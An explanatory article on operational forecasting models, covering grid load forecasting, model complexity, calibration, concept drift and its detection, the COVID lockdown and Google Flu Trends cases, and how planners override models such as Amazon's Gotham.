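# Simple causal models, complex forecasting models and human judgment in safety-critical operations

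## What do forecasting models do in operations, and what does it mean to override one?

An operational forecast is a prediction that an organisation makes routinely to decide what to do next, such as tomorrow's electricity load, a river's level in 48 hours or next week's demand for a spare part. Many of these forecasts now come from data-driven models, which relate inputs to outputs mainly through patterns in past data rather than known mechanisms. The largest contain billions of fitted numbers. Engineers choose the models' inputs. Operators are the trained staff who run a grid or a plant in real time, usually from a control room, and they can change a forecast or act against it. Whether they should depends on the kind of model, the kind of decision and the time available.

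### From a load forecast to a running power station

Electricity is hard to store on a large scale, so a grid operator has to estimate demand in advance. PJM runs the grid for more than 67 million people in 13 US states and the District of Columbia. According to PJM's *Load Forecasting*, a page for the general public, its staff prepare an hourly forecast for the next seven days and a five-minute forecast for the next six hours. They aim to be within 3 percent of actual use.

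PJM's hourly load forecast uses past load, past weather, the day of the week, whether the day is a holiday, and a weather forecast, which PJM (2023) describes as a weighted average of three vendors' forecasts. On hot days, load rises by about 2,600 megawatts for each extra degree Fahrenheit, so a weather forecast three degrees too low would leave the load forecast nearly 8,000 megawatts short, roughly the output of eight large nuclear reactors. Neural networks and programs that search for similar past days turn the inputs into several candidate forecasts, and dispatchers in the control room adjust the result throughout their shift.

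The forecast then feeds unit commitment, the decision about which generators to have ready. Papavasiliou, in *Unit Commitment*, puts this step 24 to 36 hours before real time, because generating units take time to start and to change their output. It also costs money: a utility that commits a unit accepts the start-up costs, as LibreTexts' *Economic Dispatch and Operations of Electric Utilities* explains. PJM schedules the cheapest generation that will cover the forecast plus a reserve against the sudden loss of a generator. On the day itself, a second calculation called economic dispatch uses the five-minute forecast to choose the cheapest mix of plants from moment to moment. (PJM's day-ahead market is a separate matter. It runs on the demand that buyers bid, and PJM's own forecast plays no part in it.)

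A forecast that is too high keeps power stations on standby unnecessarily, while one that is too low can leave the grid short of reserve in an emergency.

### How the models work, and how many parameters they have

A parameter is a number inside a model that its makers fit to past data. Exponential smoothing, the smallest model in common use, has one parameter, α. Portland State University's *Exponential Smoothing Forecasting* explains that each new forecast is the last forecast corrected by a fraction α of its error.

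$$\hat Y_{t+1} = \hat Y_t + \alpha\,(Y_t - \hat Y_t)$$

If the forecast was 30,000 megawatts, the actual load was 31,000 and α is 0.2, the next forecast is 30,200. In practice, α is usually between 0.1 and 0.3. Versions that also account for trend and seasonality have three such parameters.

A regression predicts load as a weighted sum of inputs, typically with tens of coefficients, one for each input. ERCOT (2025), the grid operator for most of Texas, builds its base long-term forecast from linear regressions on weather, calendar variables and data on customers' premises. ERCOT uses this forecast for planning years ahead, not for daily operation, but the technique is the same.

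Additive models replace the straight lines of a regression with curves. Das, Brégère and colleagues (2025), in *AutoML Algorithms for Online Generalized Additive Model Selection*, note that forecasters have used them widely for electricity demand over the past two decades. Expected load is a sum of effects,

$$E[Y_t \mid X_t] = \sum_{k=1}^{K} f_k(X_{k,t}),$$

where each $f_k$ is a curve for one input, such as temperature, or a surface for a pair of inputs. Each curve is itself a weighted sum of fixed shapes, and the weights are the parameters. *Hierarchical transfer learning with applications for electricity load forecasting* (2021) gives enough detail about a French example for a rough count. It has a separate model for every half-hour of the day, with 20 knots (joints in the curve) for the time of year, 10 for each of two temperature series, 5 for the date, and a 3-by-5 grid for date and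 temperature together. That makes about 60 coefficients per half-hour and nearly 3,000 for one region. The fitting method penalises jagged curves, so the effective number is lower.

Boosted trees are harder to picture. A decision tree sorts cases by yes-or-no questions (is it above 25 degrees? is it a Sunday?) and assigns a number to each final group. Boosting adds up the outputs of hundreds of small trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier trees. *Electricity Load and Peak Forecasting* (Rubattu, Maroni and Corani, 2023) describes the method's use in an energy forecasting competition. A model of 500 trees with 31 final groups each would hold 15,500 output values and 15,000 thresholds for the questions.

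Time series foundation models, at the far end of the range, are neural networks that developers train in advance on series from many fields and then apply to a new series, often with no further fitting. Kaljevic, Arzola and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models for Load Forecasting Under Covariate Uncertainty*, tested four models with 11.4 million to 200 million parameters on day-ahead electricity load. Khwaja, Lettieri and colleagues (2026), in *Toto 2.0*, released a family of models with 4 million to 2.5 billion parameters and compared it with a rival that has 8.3 billion. They trained the family on synthetic series (57.5 percent) and a software company's records of its own computer systems (42.5 percent). Models with so many parameters are hard for a person to correct because no single parameter stands for anything an operator would recognise.

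"High-dimensional" can refer to a model's number of parameters or its number of inputs. Moirai 2.0 has 11.4 million parameters, but its only input is past load. A regression on 500 weather stations would have 500 inputs and only about 500 parameters.

Inputs also differ in when they become available. *Time Flies When You Parallelise* (2026) distinguishes past values of the quantity being forecast, other series available only up to the present, and series known in advance, such as holidays. Tomorrow's temperature fits none of these neatly, because a grid operator has only a forecast of it. Kaljevic and colleagues measured how this affects accuracy, using data from a North American utility where temperature was the only weather input. Their best pretrained model had an average error of 1.99 percent with exact future temperatures and 2.69 percent with none. With very noisy future temperatures,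 the error rose to 5.62 percent, which was worse than using no future temperatures at all.

### Interpretable, causal and simple are different properties

A trained user can follow an interpretable model from input to output. In an additive load model, an engineer can read from the temperature curve how much a temperature of minus five adds, subtract the Sunday effect and calculate the forecast by hand. Das and colleagues let each input enter the formula only once so that users could interpret the result.

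A post-hoc explanation is an account of an opaque model's output that a separate method produces afterwards. LIME, for example, fits a small, readable model to the large model's behaviour around a single prediction, while SHAP divides a prediction into contributions from each input. An engineer might read that cold weather "contributed" 3,000 megawatts, but the network did not reach its forecast by adding 3,000 megawatts for cold. In *Hierarchical Neural Additive Models for Interpretable Demand Forecasts*, a study of retail sales, Feddersen and Cleophas (2024) regard such explanations as over-simplified approximations. Their own model adds weekday, promotion and holiday effects to a base level of demand, but its interpretability is also limited because an opaque neural network sets the size of each effect.

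Neither kind of readability makes a model causal. A purely predictive model captures which things usually occur together, while a causal model states what influences what, and so also predicts the effect of an action. Suppose a chemical plant's operators start a backup cooling pump whenever a reactor runs hot. In the plant's records, the pump tends to be running when the temperature is high, so a predictive model can rightly treat a running pump as a sign of heat. But if the operators use that model to predict the effect of starting the pump now, it will predict a hotter reactor. A causal model in which the pump removes heat will correctly predict a cooler one. Labels don't show whether a model is causal. Feddersen and Cleophas, for example, call some of their inputs "causal covariates" while stating that the model "does not prove or assume causality in the strict sense".

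Physics-based models, which engineers build from known physical laws, are causal but aren't necessarily simple. A weather model solves equations for air, heat and moisture at millions of points, so no forecaster can follow the calculation by eye. Exponential smoothing is simple enough to do on paper, but it isn't causal because it leaves out what drives demand.

### Single numbers, ranges and calibration

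A point forecast is a single number, while a probabilistic forecast gives a range of outcomes with probabilities, often as quantiles. The 0.9 quantile, for example, is the level that load should stay below nine times in ten. The models of Khwaja and colleagues produce nine quantiles, from 0.1 to 0.9. During training, a forecast $\hat q$ for quantile τ incurs a penalty of τ for each unit by which the actual value exceeds it, and 1 − τ for each unit by which the actual value falls short. Raising $\hat q$ slightly therefore lowers the penalty by τ per unit when the outcome lies above it and raises the penalty by 1 − τ per unit when the outcome lies below. On average, these changes cancel when the outcome lies below $\hat q$ with probability τ, so the expected penalty is lowest when $\hat q$ is the τ quantile.

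A planner can use the same arithmetic to choose a quantile. If a shortage costs nine times as much per unit as a surplus, planning to the 0.9 quantile is cheapest. Olavson's *Humans-in-the-loop forecasting* describes a commercial example, in which Google plans data-centre space to a high quantile because empty space costs much less than a shortage. Grid operators can do something similar by replacing the point forecast used in traditional unit commitment with many load scenarios, each with a probability, as in *Toward Scalable Stochastic Unit Commitment*.

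All this relies on calibration, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Over 1,000 hours, load should exceed a calibrated 0.9 quantile about 100 times. Calibration alone is a weak guarantee, because a forecaster who issued the same wide range every day could be perfectly calibrated but useless, and good calibration over a year can hide bad calibration in the few dangerous hours. The quantiles may also not extend to the rare events that matter. Three of the four pretrained models that Kaljevic and colleagues tested give no quantiles beyond 0.1 and 0.9, and the fourth gives none beyond 0.01 and 0.99, so an accident expected once in 10,000 hours lies outside the range of all four.

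### Where a person can step in

A person overrides a model by replacing or adjusting its output, or an input or assumption behind it. For example, a forecaster who sees a cold front arriving early can replace the temperature forecast used by the load model and let the model run as usual. Knowing where past errors came from helps forecasters decide whether to intervene at the input. ERCOT reruns its load models with the weather that occurred, and any remaining error comes from the models rather than the weather forecast.

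Assumptions include the choice of model. ERCOT publishes the hourly forecasts of all its load models and marks the one in use, so switching models is an intervention even though nobody types in a number. PJM has a tool that suggests similar past days, and the operator picks from them. In the retail model of Feddersen and Cleophas, an analyst who expects an unusual holiday could change only the holiday effect.

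The most direct way to override a forecasting model is to change its output. PJM (2020) reports that its operators modify the current and next-day forecasts based on experience and judgement. Mago, in *Wind and Solar Forecasting Practices at ERCOT*, reports that in 2015 the Texas grid operator gained the ability to override wind forecasts by hand for weather that the forecasting process misses. One model's output is often the input to another calculation, and ERCOT uses these wind forecasts in its unit commitment.

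Finally, a person can leave the forecast unchanged but act differently, for instance by committing one more generator than the forecast requires. Strictly, this does not override the model. It also leaves less evidence, because an engineer who later compares forecasts with outcomes will not see the operator's judgement.

### Commercial decisions and safety decisions

A safety decision is one in which an error can injure people or cause a major accident. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cyber security agencies, use a similar definition in guidance written with seven partner agencies, where "safety" means physical safety around control systems that can harm people or property.

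A supermarket that orders too much yoghurt marks it down and orders less next time. The loss is small and reversible, and the forecaster can judge the model against thousands of similar orders every week. A runaway reaction in a chemical plant can kill people, and nobody can undo it. Such reactions are also so rare that a plant may have none in its records, which leaves little data for training or testing a data-driven model. Load forecasting lies between these two cases. An error costs money on most days, but it can contribute to a blackout during extreme cold when several generators are out of service.

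The time people have to intervene varies independently of this division. Olavson holds that forecasts updated at least daily leave no time for human review. That is plausible at a company with very many parallel series, but it is not a general rule, since PJM's dispatchers revise a forecast for ten zones during their shift. In a plant, the relevant measure is the process safety time, which is the time between the start of a dangerous deviation and the harmful event if nobody acts.

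### The layers of protection in a plant

Plants split decisions between automatic systems and a human operator. In routine control, automatic controllers read sensors and adjust valves or heaters to hold the process at its target. If that fails, an alarm goes off, and the operator has to notice it, work out the cause and act. If the process still crosses a fixed limit, an independent automatic system, called the safety instrumented system, brings the plant to a safe state. It normally has its own sensors, logic and valves, so that a fault in routine control does not disable it as well.

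A hypothetical vessel runs at 150 °C and bursts at 200 °C. If cooling fails and the temperature rises by 2 °C a minute, the vessel bursts after 25 minutes, which is its process safety time. An alarm sounds at 165 °C, after 7.5 minutes, and the safety instrumented system trips at 180 °C, after 15 minutes. The operator therefore has 7.5 of the 25 minutes to respond to the alarm, and the automatic shutdown has the last 10 to take effect.

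Data-driven models mostly enter at the first two layers. CISA and ASD's ACSC describe small pre-trained models inside some local controllers, and larger predictive models that monitor plant data for early signs of trouble and alert the operator. A good warning adds to the operator's seven and a half minutes. But a model can drift when the plant no longer matches the data it was trained on. It can then waste that time with a false alarm, or miss a real problem while an operator who has come to rely on it is looking elsewhere.

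## How does a forecasting model drift off track, and how soon can people tell?

A model that forecast well last year can forecast badly this year without being altered, because conditions now differ from those in its training data. Researchers often call this concept drift. Jakobs (2025), in *Explainable and Interpretable Time Series Forecasting and Predictive Maintenance*, considers it particularly troubling for forecasting because traditional methods assume that the patterns in a series stay fixed.

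### Three ways for a model to drift

A forecasting model can drift when its inputs move outside the range it learned from. BMW forecasts how many units will pass each checkpoint on its assembly lines, mostly from counts over the previous four hours. *Improving Automotive Production Forecasts via Explainable AI-Driven Feature Pruning* (Ferreira, 2025) describes a supplier outage that disrupted production in a way that did not appear in the historical data. A failing sensor in a chemical plant has a similar effect, because it changes the numbers that reach the model even though the process is unchanged.

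The relationship between inputs and outcome can also change while the inputs look ordinary. A mild Tuesday in late March 2020 had much the same temperature and calendar values as a mild Tuesday a year earlier, but offices were shut and electricity load was lower.

Finally, people's use of a model can change the data it later learns from. Suppose a model warns that a pump is about to fail and engineers replace the pump. The plant's records now show the warning signs with no failure after them, and a model retrained on those records may treat the signs as harmless. Overriding a forecast can have a similar effect in commerce. When a planner cuts a demand forecast, the shop stocks less, which limits what it can sell, and the low sales seem to prove the planner right. *Why does forecasting fail?*, a textbook chapter, gives a public-health example in which a forecast shortage of intensive-care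 beds leads a government to impose a lockdown, which reduces the need for beds. Comparing that forecast only with the outcome would count it as an error, even though it served its purpose.

### How long a small bias stays hidden

Suppose the hourly errors of a load forecast average zero, with a standard deviation of 100 megawatts (MW), and the model then acquires a bias of 50 MW. In any single hour the noise hides the bias, so an engineer averages the errors. The average of $n$ independent errors has a standard error of $100/\sqrt{n}$. If the alarm sounds at three standard errors, the bias reaches the threshold when

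$$50 = 3 \times \frac{100}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad n = \left(\frac{3}{0.5}\right)^2 = 36.$$

That is a day and a half. Even then the alarm sounds only about half the time, because the average is equally likely to fall above or below the threshold. The engineer needs about 73 hours for a 90 percent chance of an alarm.

Both figures assume that the averaging starts in the same hour as the bias, but in practice nobody knows when that is. A moving average over the past week still contains many unbiased hours, so it would typically need about 78 hours to reach its own threshold. The size of the bias matters even more, because the delay is inversely proportional to its square. A bias of 200 MW reaches the threshold in a little over two hours, while one of 10 MW takes more than five weeks.

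Real errors are also correlated. If a forecast is too high at 3 p.m. because the day is cooler than expected, it will probably be too high at 4 p.m. too, so the later error adds little information. When neighbouring errors have a correlation of $\rho$ that fades steadily as the hours get further apart, the number of hours needed to detect drift grows by a factor of about $(1+\rho)/(1-\rho)$. With $\rho = 0.8$ the factor is nine, and 36 hours become 324, or nearly two weeks. An engineer who ignores the correlation and keeps the old threshold will get false alarms. *Enhancing Energy System Models Using Better Load Forecasts* (2023) found high correlation in the day-ahead errors of Germany's grid operators from 2016 to 2019. The errors were also biased, with a regular pattern by time of day, so the assumption that they normally average zero was wrong too.

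The hypothetical vessel in the previous section bursts 25 minutes after it loses cooling. A 36-hour wait to detect drift is more than 80 times as long. Taking readings more often helps less than it seems, because readings taken a second apart are so alike that 36 of them carry far less information than 36 independent ones. Engineers can tell that a model needs attention by monitoring its forecast errors, but this monitoring cannot replace an alarm on the temperature itself.

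### Load forecasting in the 2020 lockdowns

The COVID-19 lockdowns caused a large, sudden drift whose date everyone knew. Électricité de France (EDF), the main French electricity supplier, relies on additive models to forecast load. In *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (2020), EDF researchers Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude fitted such a model to data from 2012 to August 2019 and tracked its forecasts through the lockdown. The model kept forecasting too much load, and experts had to correct EDF's forecasts.

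Detection was not the difficulty. On the first two days the model's typical error was about 3,000 MW, nearly three times the normal size, which an error monitor would have caught within hours. The hard part was adapting with so little new data. Obst and colleagues kept the shape of every curve in the model and gave each effect a multiplier, which left about ten numbers to update for each half-hour of the day. A Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking quantities that move over time, revised the multipliers after every observation:

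$$\hat\theta_{t+1} = \hat\theta_t + K_t\,(y_t - \hat y_t)$$

Here $\hat\theta$ holds the multipliers, the bracket is the latest error, and $K_t$ sets how far each multiplier moves in response, as α does in exponential smoothing. The researchers entered the start of the lockdown by hand, which made $K_t$ jump on that date. They also combined a dozen forecasts, giving more weight to those that had recently done well.

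| Average error (percent) | Sept 2019 to 15 March 2020 | 16 March to 15 April | 16 April to 7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive model, not adapted | 1.39 | 4.83 | 3.12 |
| Kalman filter with lockdown date | – | 2.73 | 1.62 |
| Blend of forecasts | 1.28 | 2.54 | 1.49 |

One member of the blend treated every day as a Saturday. On its own it was worse than the unadapted model, but its forecasts were too low while the others' were too high, and including it cut the blend's error in the first month from 3.01 to 2.54 percent. Another version used the changes in demand already seen in Italy, which had locked down a week earlier. This reduced the typical error on the first two days to about 2,000 MW, but the forecasts were badly off in the second month because Italian demand recovered sooner. All these figures somewhat overstate the models' accuracy, since the test used observed temperatures rather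 than forecast ones.

In the United States, forecasters did much of the adapting themselves. ISO New England's *Forecasting consumer demand during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020) describes how the grid operator's staff estimated what demand would have been without the pandemic, then adjusted the estimate based on recent days and weeks. Demand was 3 to 5 percent lower than expected, and its daily pattern resembled that of a snow day. Tomich's *Power forecasters struggle to find grid's 'new normal'* (2020) reports that at MISO, which runs the grid across much of the central United States, weekday peaks had moved from 8 a.m. towards lunchtime and load kept changing from day to day. MISO was forecasting too high, but its staff worried about forecasting too low once businesses reopened. Neither MISO nor PJM had seen any effect on reliability by mid-April.

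Forecast errors during the COVID-19 pandemic were modest on average. *Quantitative Assessment of U.S. Bulk Power Systems and Market Operations during COVID-19* (Ruan, Wu and colleagues, 2021) compared day-ahead forecasts in seven US electricity markets with those of the year before. The mean error was 3.1 percent in May 2020, up from 2.4 percent in May 2019, but by July it was lower than a year earlier. California's error in May was 6.0 percent, up from 2.7 percent a year earlier, while New York's forecasts were more accurate than in 2019 in every month from March to July. These figures reflect both the models and the corrections people made, so we cannot tell from them how much either contributed. *Using Mobility for Electrical Load Forecasting During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020) found that accurate forecasting was still a challenge in Germany and California on sample days in April, despite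 manual adjustments and after more than a month of people staying at home.

### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends, a public-health tool, went wrong less abruptly than the load models and stayed wrong for much longer. Google launched it in 2008 to estimate from web searches the share of US doctor visits that were for flu-like illness, up to two weeks before the official figures came out. *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) traces its history. Google's engineers selected 45 variables from 50 million search queries, and in a first test the estimates correlated at 0.97 with the official data. In 2009 the model missed the swine flu, which spread in summer, whereas flu in the training data peaked in winter. Google then raised the number of variables to about 160. From August 2011 to September 2013, the new version's estimates were too high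 in 100 of 108 weeks, sometimes by more than half. Google updated the model twice more and closed it in 2015.

The official figures kept arriving, so the bias was easy to see. If each estimate had been equally likely to be too high or too low, independently of the others, the chance of ten overestimates in a row would have been about one in a thousand. Google's explanation, quoted in *Continuous Artificial Prediction Markets as a Syndromic Surveillance Technique* (2020), was that heavy media coverage of the flu season had prompted many more flu-related searches. The relation between searching and being ill had changed. *Some models are useful, but for how long?* (2024) treats the episode mainly as a failure to refit the model, though it counts only the 2009 update.

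Katsikopoulos and colleagues compared Google's estimates with a rule that has no fitted parameters and predicts that this week's share will equal last week's official figure. From 2007 to 2015, the rule had an average error of 0.20 percentage points, and Google Flu Trends had 0.38. The official figures were later revised, so a forecaster at the time would have had only the first release. With first-release figures, the error was 0.27 for the rule and 0.42 for Google Flu Trends, so most of the rule's advantage remains.

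The simple rule adapts at once because it uses only the newest observation, so the result does not show that short formulas beat long ones. *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"* warns against confusing simplicity with adaptability, and a more complex model can use the newest observation too. In *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO*, Kou (2015) added past flu levels to the search data, and the resulting model outperformed every earlier search-based model, including the latest version of Google's. Moss (2021), in *Commentary on "Transparent modeling of influenza incidence"*, objects that a one-week lead is too short for health services to prepare, but agrees that the simple rule is a useful benchmark. FluSight, the US government's flu forecasting competition, now includes a simple baseline of this kind.

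### Retraining, updating and alarms

Regular retraining is now a common precaution. *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (2025) distinguishes periodic retraining, which follows a fixed schedule, from informed retraining, which starts when a detector signals drift. *A Benchmark for Electrical Load Forecasting Across Grid Levels* (2026) trains new models every month wherever its test data cover at least a year, using the latest month for validation and all earlier data for training. Data from after a break on 1 March would therefore first be used for training on 1 May, although the forecasts of a model that takes recent load as an input could reflect part of the change sooner.

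More frequent retraining does not always help. *On the retraining frequency of global models in retail demand forecasting* (2025) found that point forecasts did best when models were retrained every three to four weeks on one retail dataset and every eight to ten weeks on another. Probabilistic forecasts needed retraining about twice as often. *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025) also concludes that models trained on many time series at once do not need continuous retraining. But these results are averages over long periods, so they are a poor guide to how soon to retrain after a sudden disruption such as a lockdown.

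The alternative is to update the model a little after each observation, as the Kalman filter did in France, but any method that responds to change also responds to noise. In the earlier example, a 50 MW bias raises the typical error from 100 MW to 112 MW. Correcting the bias by exponential smoothing of past errors lowers the typical error to about 105 MW if α is 0.2. If α is 0.5, the correction arrives sooner but is so noisy that the typical error rises to about 115 MW, more than if the bias were left alone. Some systems therefore update only when a detector finds drift. On commercial cloud-computing workloads, *AdaptLSTM* (2026) achieved more than half the error reduction of constant updating with a fifth of the computation.

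People can also give a forecasting model the date of a change. In *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change*, Dudley, Bi and colleagues (2026) gave pretrained foundation models this date, which improved the models' forecasts of infectious disease and financial volatility without retraining.

Monitoring starts with a record of past errors, which many businesses do not keep, according to *Why does forecasting fail?* With that record, engineers can run an automatic detector, but they have to trade off missed drifts against false alarms. *What Changed?* (2026) tested common detectors at their default settings on artificial data. ADWIN missed 60 percent of the drifts in one type of data stream, and when it did detect a drift, it needed between 56 and 5,320 observations. At one observation an hour, the upper figure is more than seven months. DDM missed only 5 percent but had a false-alarm rate of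 0.65. Published delays can also make a detector look better than it is, because the usual measure leaves out the drifts the detector never found, according to *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026).

Other detectors monitor the inputs, so they can raise an alarm before outcomes are known. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, tested five of them over 30 simulated days on census data without drift. The population stability index, which is popular in industry, gave a false alarm on all 30 days when each daily batch held 50 records, and on fewer than two days when it held 200. An hourly load series would take more than eight days to supply 200 values. A detector called MMD gave almost no false alarms but missed nearly all the drift that Singh then introduced. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the distributions of old and new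 values, was the best compromise. It gave few false alarms and detected large shifts on up to 90 percent of days.

Ferreira proposes an alarm based on feature attributions, the scores that post-hoc explanations give to each input. The system ranks the inputs by importance and flags drift when the ranking no longer resembles an earlier one. In principle, this could reveal trouble before the forecasts go visibly wrong. Ferreira uses two scores, SHAP values and permutation importance. SHAP values depend only on the model and its inputs, so they can't trigger the alarm if the model is fixed and only the relation between inputs and outcome changes. Permutation importance measures how much accuracy falls when one input is shuffled, so it can detect such a change, but only once the outcomes are known. Ferreira reports that removing weak inputs cut the average error from 4.98 to 4.31 percent, which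 is useful in a commercial setting but has no bearing on how early the alarm would sound.

A forecast made of readable parts can help people find the source of a drift. *Extending Load Forecasting from Zonal Aggregates to Individual Nodes* (2025) suggests that an operator using such a forecast during a lockdown could expect the temperature effect to hold and the weekly pattern to change, then check this against recent errors at individual points on the grid.

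### Do adaptive complex models recover faster than simple ones?

There is little sign that they do, though few comparisons directly measure how fast models recover. Most of the evidence is average error some time after a break. *Position* (2026) proposes measuring time-to-recovery, the number of time steps until a model's error returns to its pre-break level.

The most direct comparison comes from a competition to forecast electricity load in an undisclosed location in January and February 2021, when demand was still unstable. The load averaged about 1,100 MW. In *State-Space Models Win the IEEE DataPort Competition*, de Vilmarest and Goude (2021) applied six versions of adaptation to four models.

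| Average error (MW) | Not adapted | Best adaptation | Worst adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregression (past load only) | 14.6 | 14.3 | 27.9 |
| Linear regression | 22.8 | 11.2 | 15.7 |
| Additive model | 22.7 | 12.4 | 28.4 |
| Small neural network | 16.7 | 12.3 | 35.4 |

The neural network was much more accurate than the linear regression without adaptation, but slightly less accurate with the best adaptation. The regression was also the only model that improved under all six versions of adaptation, whereas a poor choice of version doubled the network's error. The team changed its method from day to day and had an error of 10.84 MW, but would have had 10.51 MW if it had kept its first strategy. These results come from one place over 30 days, and the network was tiny, with two layers of 15 and 10 neurons. The researchers updated only its last set of weights. Researchers still use the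 competition as a test, and *Forecasting time series with constraints* (2025) pairs it with data from the energy crisis.

Jakobs used a method that chooses between a linear model and a deep neural network at each step. Accuracy stayed about the same even though the method rarely chose the network.

Today's pretrained models are far larger, and they respond to recent data without refitting. *Foundation or Formula?* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026) tested Google's TimesFM-3, which has 330 million parameters, on artificial series with a jump in level 70 percent of the way through the history. Its point forecasts were mildly better than those from classical methods, but the difference was clearer in the forecast ranges. Ranges meant to contain 80 percent of outcomes contained 83 to 89 percent for TimesFM-3 and at least 97 percent for every classical method, because the jump had inflated the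 classical estimates of noise. An operator who used the classical ranges to plan reserves would hold too much. The test covered only a clean jump in level, whereas a lockdown also changes the daily pattern and the effect of the weekday.

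## Why is a model with very many parameters hard for a person to correct?

When people know that a forecasting model has drifted, they need a way to add their knowledge of the change to the model. Sometimes they know about a change before it appears in the data, for instance that a factory will close on Monday or that a new delivery service will keep sales high for years. In a small model, such knowledge often corresponds to a parameter. If the model has a growth rate, a planner who learns that growth will be 5 percent can enter that number. In a network with 200 million parameters, no single parameter is the growth rate, so the planner has no obvious place to enter it.

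### One correction can change many forecasts

Suppose a load model has two parameters, a base of 30,000 megawatts (MW) and a Sunday effect of −3,000 MW. A new law lets shops open on Sundays, and a forecaster expects this to add 1,000 MW. She changes the Sunday effect to −2,000 MW. Every Sunday forecast rises by 1,000 MW, and the forecasts for other days stay the same.

Now suppose she doesn't know what either parameter stands for and can only train the model on last Sunday's error of 1,000 MW. A simple training rule makes the smallest change to the parameters (measured by the sum of squares) that removes the error. Sunday's forecast is the sum of the two parameters, so the rule adds 500 to each. Sunday is now right, but Tuesday's forecast is 500 MW too high. More generally, if such a rule corrects the forecast for situation $x$ by $\delta$, the forecast for another situation $x'$ changes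 by about

$$\Delta f(x') \approx \delta\,\frac{\nabla f(x)\cdot\nabla f(x')}{\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert^2},$$

where $\nabla f(x)$ lists how strongly the forecast for $x$ responds to each parameter. Here the lists are (1, 1) for Sunday and (1, 0) for Tuesday, so Tuesday gets half of the correction. In a large network each list has millions of entries, and nobody can tell by looking at them which other forecasts will move.

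Engineers can limit the damage by retraining the model on old and new data together, since records from a few hundred ordinary Tuesdays would bring the Tuesday forecast back down. But this requires data from the new conditions, and little is available just after a change, when a person's knowledge is most useful.

Most of the direct evidence on editing large networks comes from language models. Editing one fact in a model can unintentionally change others. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) follows Wang and colleagues (2025) in distinguishing changes to other facts about the same person or thing from changes to seemingly unrelated facts that the network represents similarly.

 

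*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) compared five editing methods and found that unwanted changes were more frequent where facts were closely coupled. Researchers can also steer a network without changing its parameters, by adding a chosen pattern to its internal activity while it runs. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) found that steering one behaviour systematically changes others.

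Correcting a large model may involve thousands of neurons, the basic units of a network, even if each one has a clear meaning. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata) argues that people can now understand most neurons, even in very large models. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that the neurons behind a fact generally represent related concepts, but that many of them usually have to be changed before a language model gets the fact wrong. The number of neurons involved also grows with the model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a model needs for each word or word fragment to keep its predictions almost unchanged, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest.

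### Amazon's demand forecasts

A case from Amazon shows what planners want from a model they can correct. In *Challenges in Achieving Explainability & Control with Supply Chain Forecasts*, Guha, Jang and Tambalotti (2025) describe how their team there forecasts total demand up to several years ahead. Planners use the forecasts to decide how much capacity to build, stock to buy and labour to hire, at a cost of billions of dollars. The team tried deep learning, which is common elsewhere in supply chains. The models were highly accurate but did not meet three requirements.

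First, related forecasts have to agree. Forecasts of revenue and parcel numbers should rest on the same assumptions about growth, and forecasts for electronics made in China and electronics made elsewhere must add up to the forecast for all electronics. Some pretrained networks forecast each series separately, and others forecast several together but offer no way to impose these rules.

Planners also need to see and change the model's long-run assumptions, such as whether a recent rise in the average sales price is permanent. Finally, the forecast has to take account of other teams' plans, such as faster delivery, but also work without them, because plans are sometimes out of date or don't exist yet. Amazon has no full record of its past plans as they stood at the time, so it can't simply train a network on them.

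The team's own model, Gotham, has been in use since 2020. It splits yearly growth into parts:

$$y_{i,t}-y_{i,t-12}=\bar g_{i,t}+\tilde g_{i,t}+(\psi_{i,t}-\psi_{i,t-12})$$

Here $y_{i,t}$ is the logarithm of demand for series $i$ in month $t$, so the left side is growth since the same month a year earlier. The trend $\bar g$ is lasting growth, and the cycle $\tilde g$ is a temporary departure from it. The shock $\psi$ covers one-off events, such as an internet outage or the extra day in a leap-year February. It appears twice because a bad month lowers growth in that month and raises it a year later.

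Shared factors keep the trends consistent:

$$\bar g_{i,t}=\sum_k \lambda_{i,k}\,f_{k,t}$$

Each factor $f_k$ stands for something a planner would recognise, such as growth in demand for clothing. The team usually sets each loading $\lambda$ by hand to 1 if the factor raises the series, −1 if it lowers it, and 0 if it has no effect. When new data raise the clothing factor, the trend rises in every series with a loading of 1 on that factor.

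Gotham is readable, but it has many coefficients because each series' cycle depends on the recent cycles of all the others. Ten series need 100 coefficients for each month of history the model uses, and 1,000 series would need a million. The team therefore models only the top-level series jointly and then models each part relative to its total. As a result, a surge in a small product line can never raise the forecast for the total.

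### A worked override

Suppose clothing sales have been growing by 10 percent a year and growth jumps to 50 percent. Such jumps have rarely lasted in the past, so Gotham attributes most of this one to the cycle and forecasts a return to 10 percent. But a planner knows that a lasting policy change caused the jump. She can enter her own estimate of the trend, which the model treats as one more noisy observation.

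In logarithms, growth of 10 percent is 0.095 and growth of 50 percent is 0.405. Let the model's trend estimate have a standard deviation of 0.10 and the planner's 0.05. (These two standard deviations are illustrative.) Weighting each estimate by the inverse of its variance gives

$$\frac{0.095/0.10^2+0.405/0.05^2}{1/0.10^2+1/0.05^2}=\frac{9.5+162}{100+400}=0.343,$$

or growth of about 41 percent. Measured growth is still 0.405, so the part left over for the cycle and shocks falls from 0.310 to 0.062. If the planner were only as certain as the model, with a standard deviation of 0.10, the result would be 0.25, or 28 percent.

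The calculation assumes the two estimates are independent. If the planner bases her 50 percent only on sales figures the model has already used, she counts the same evidence twice.

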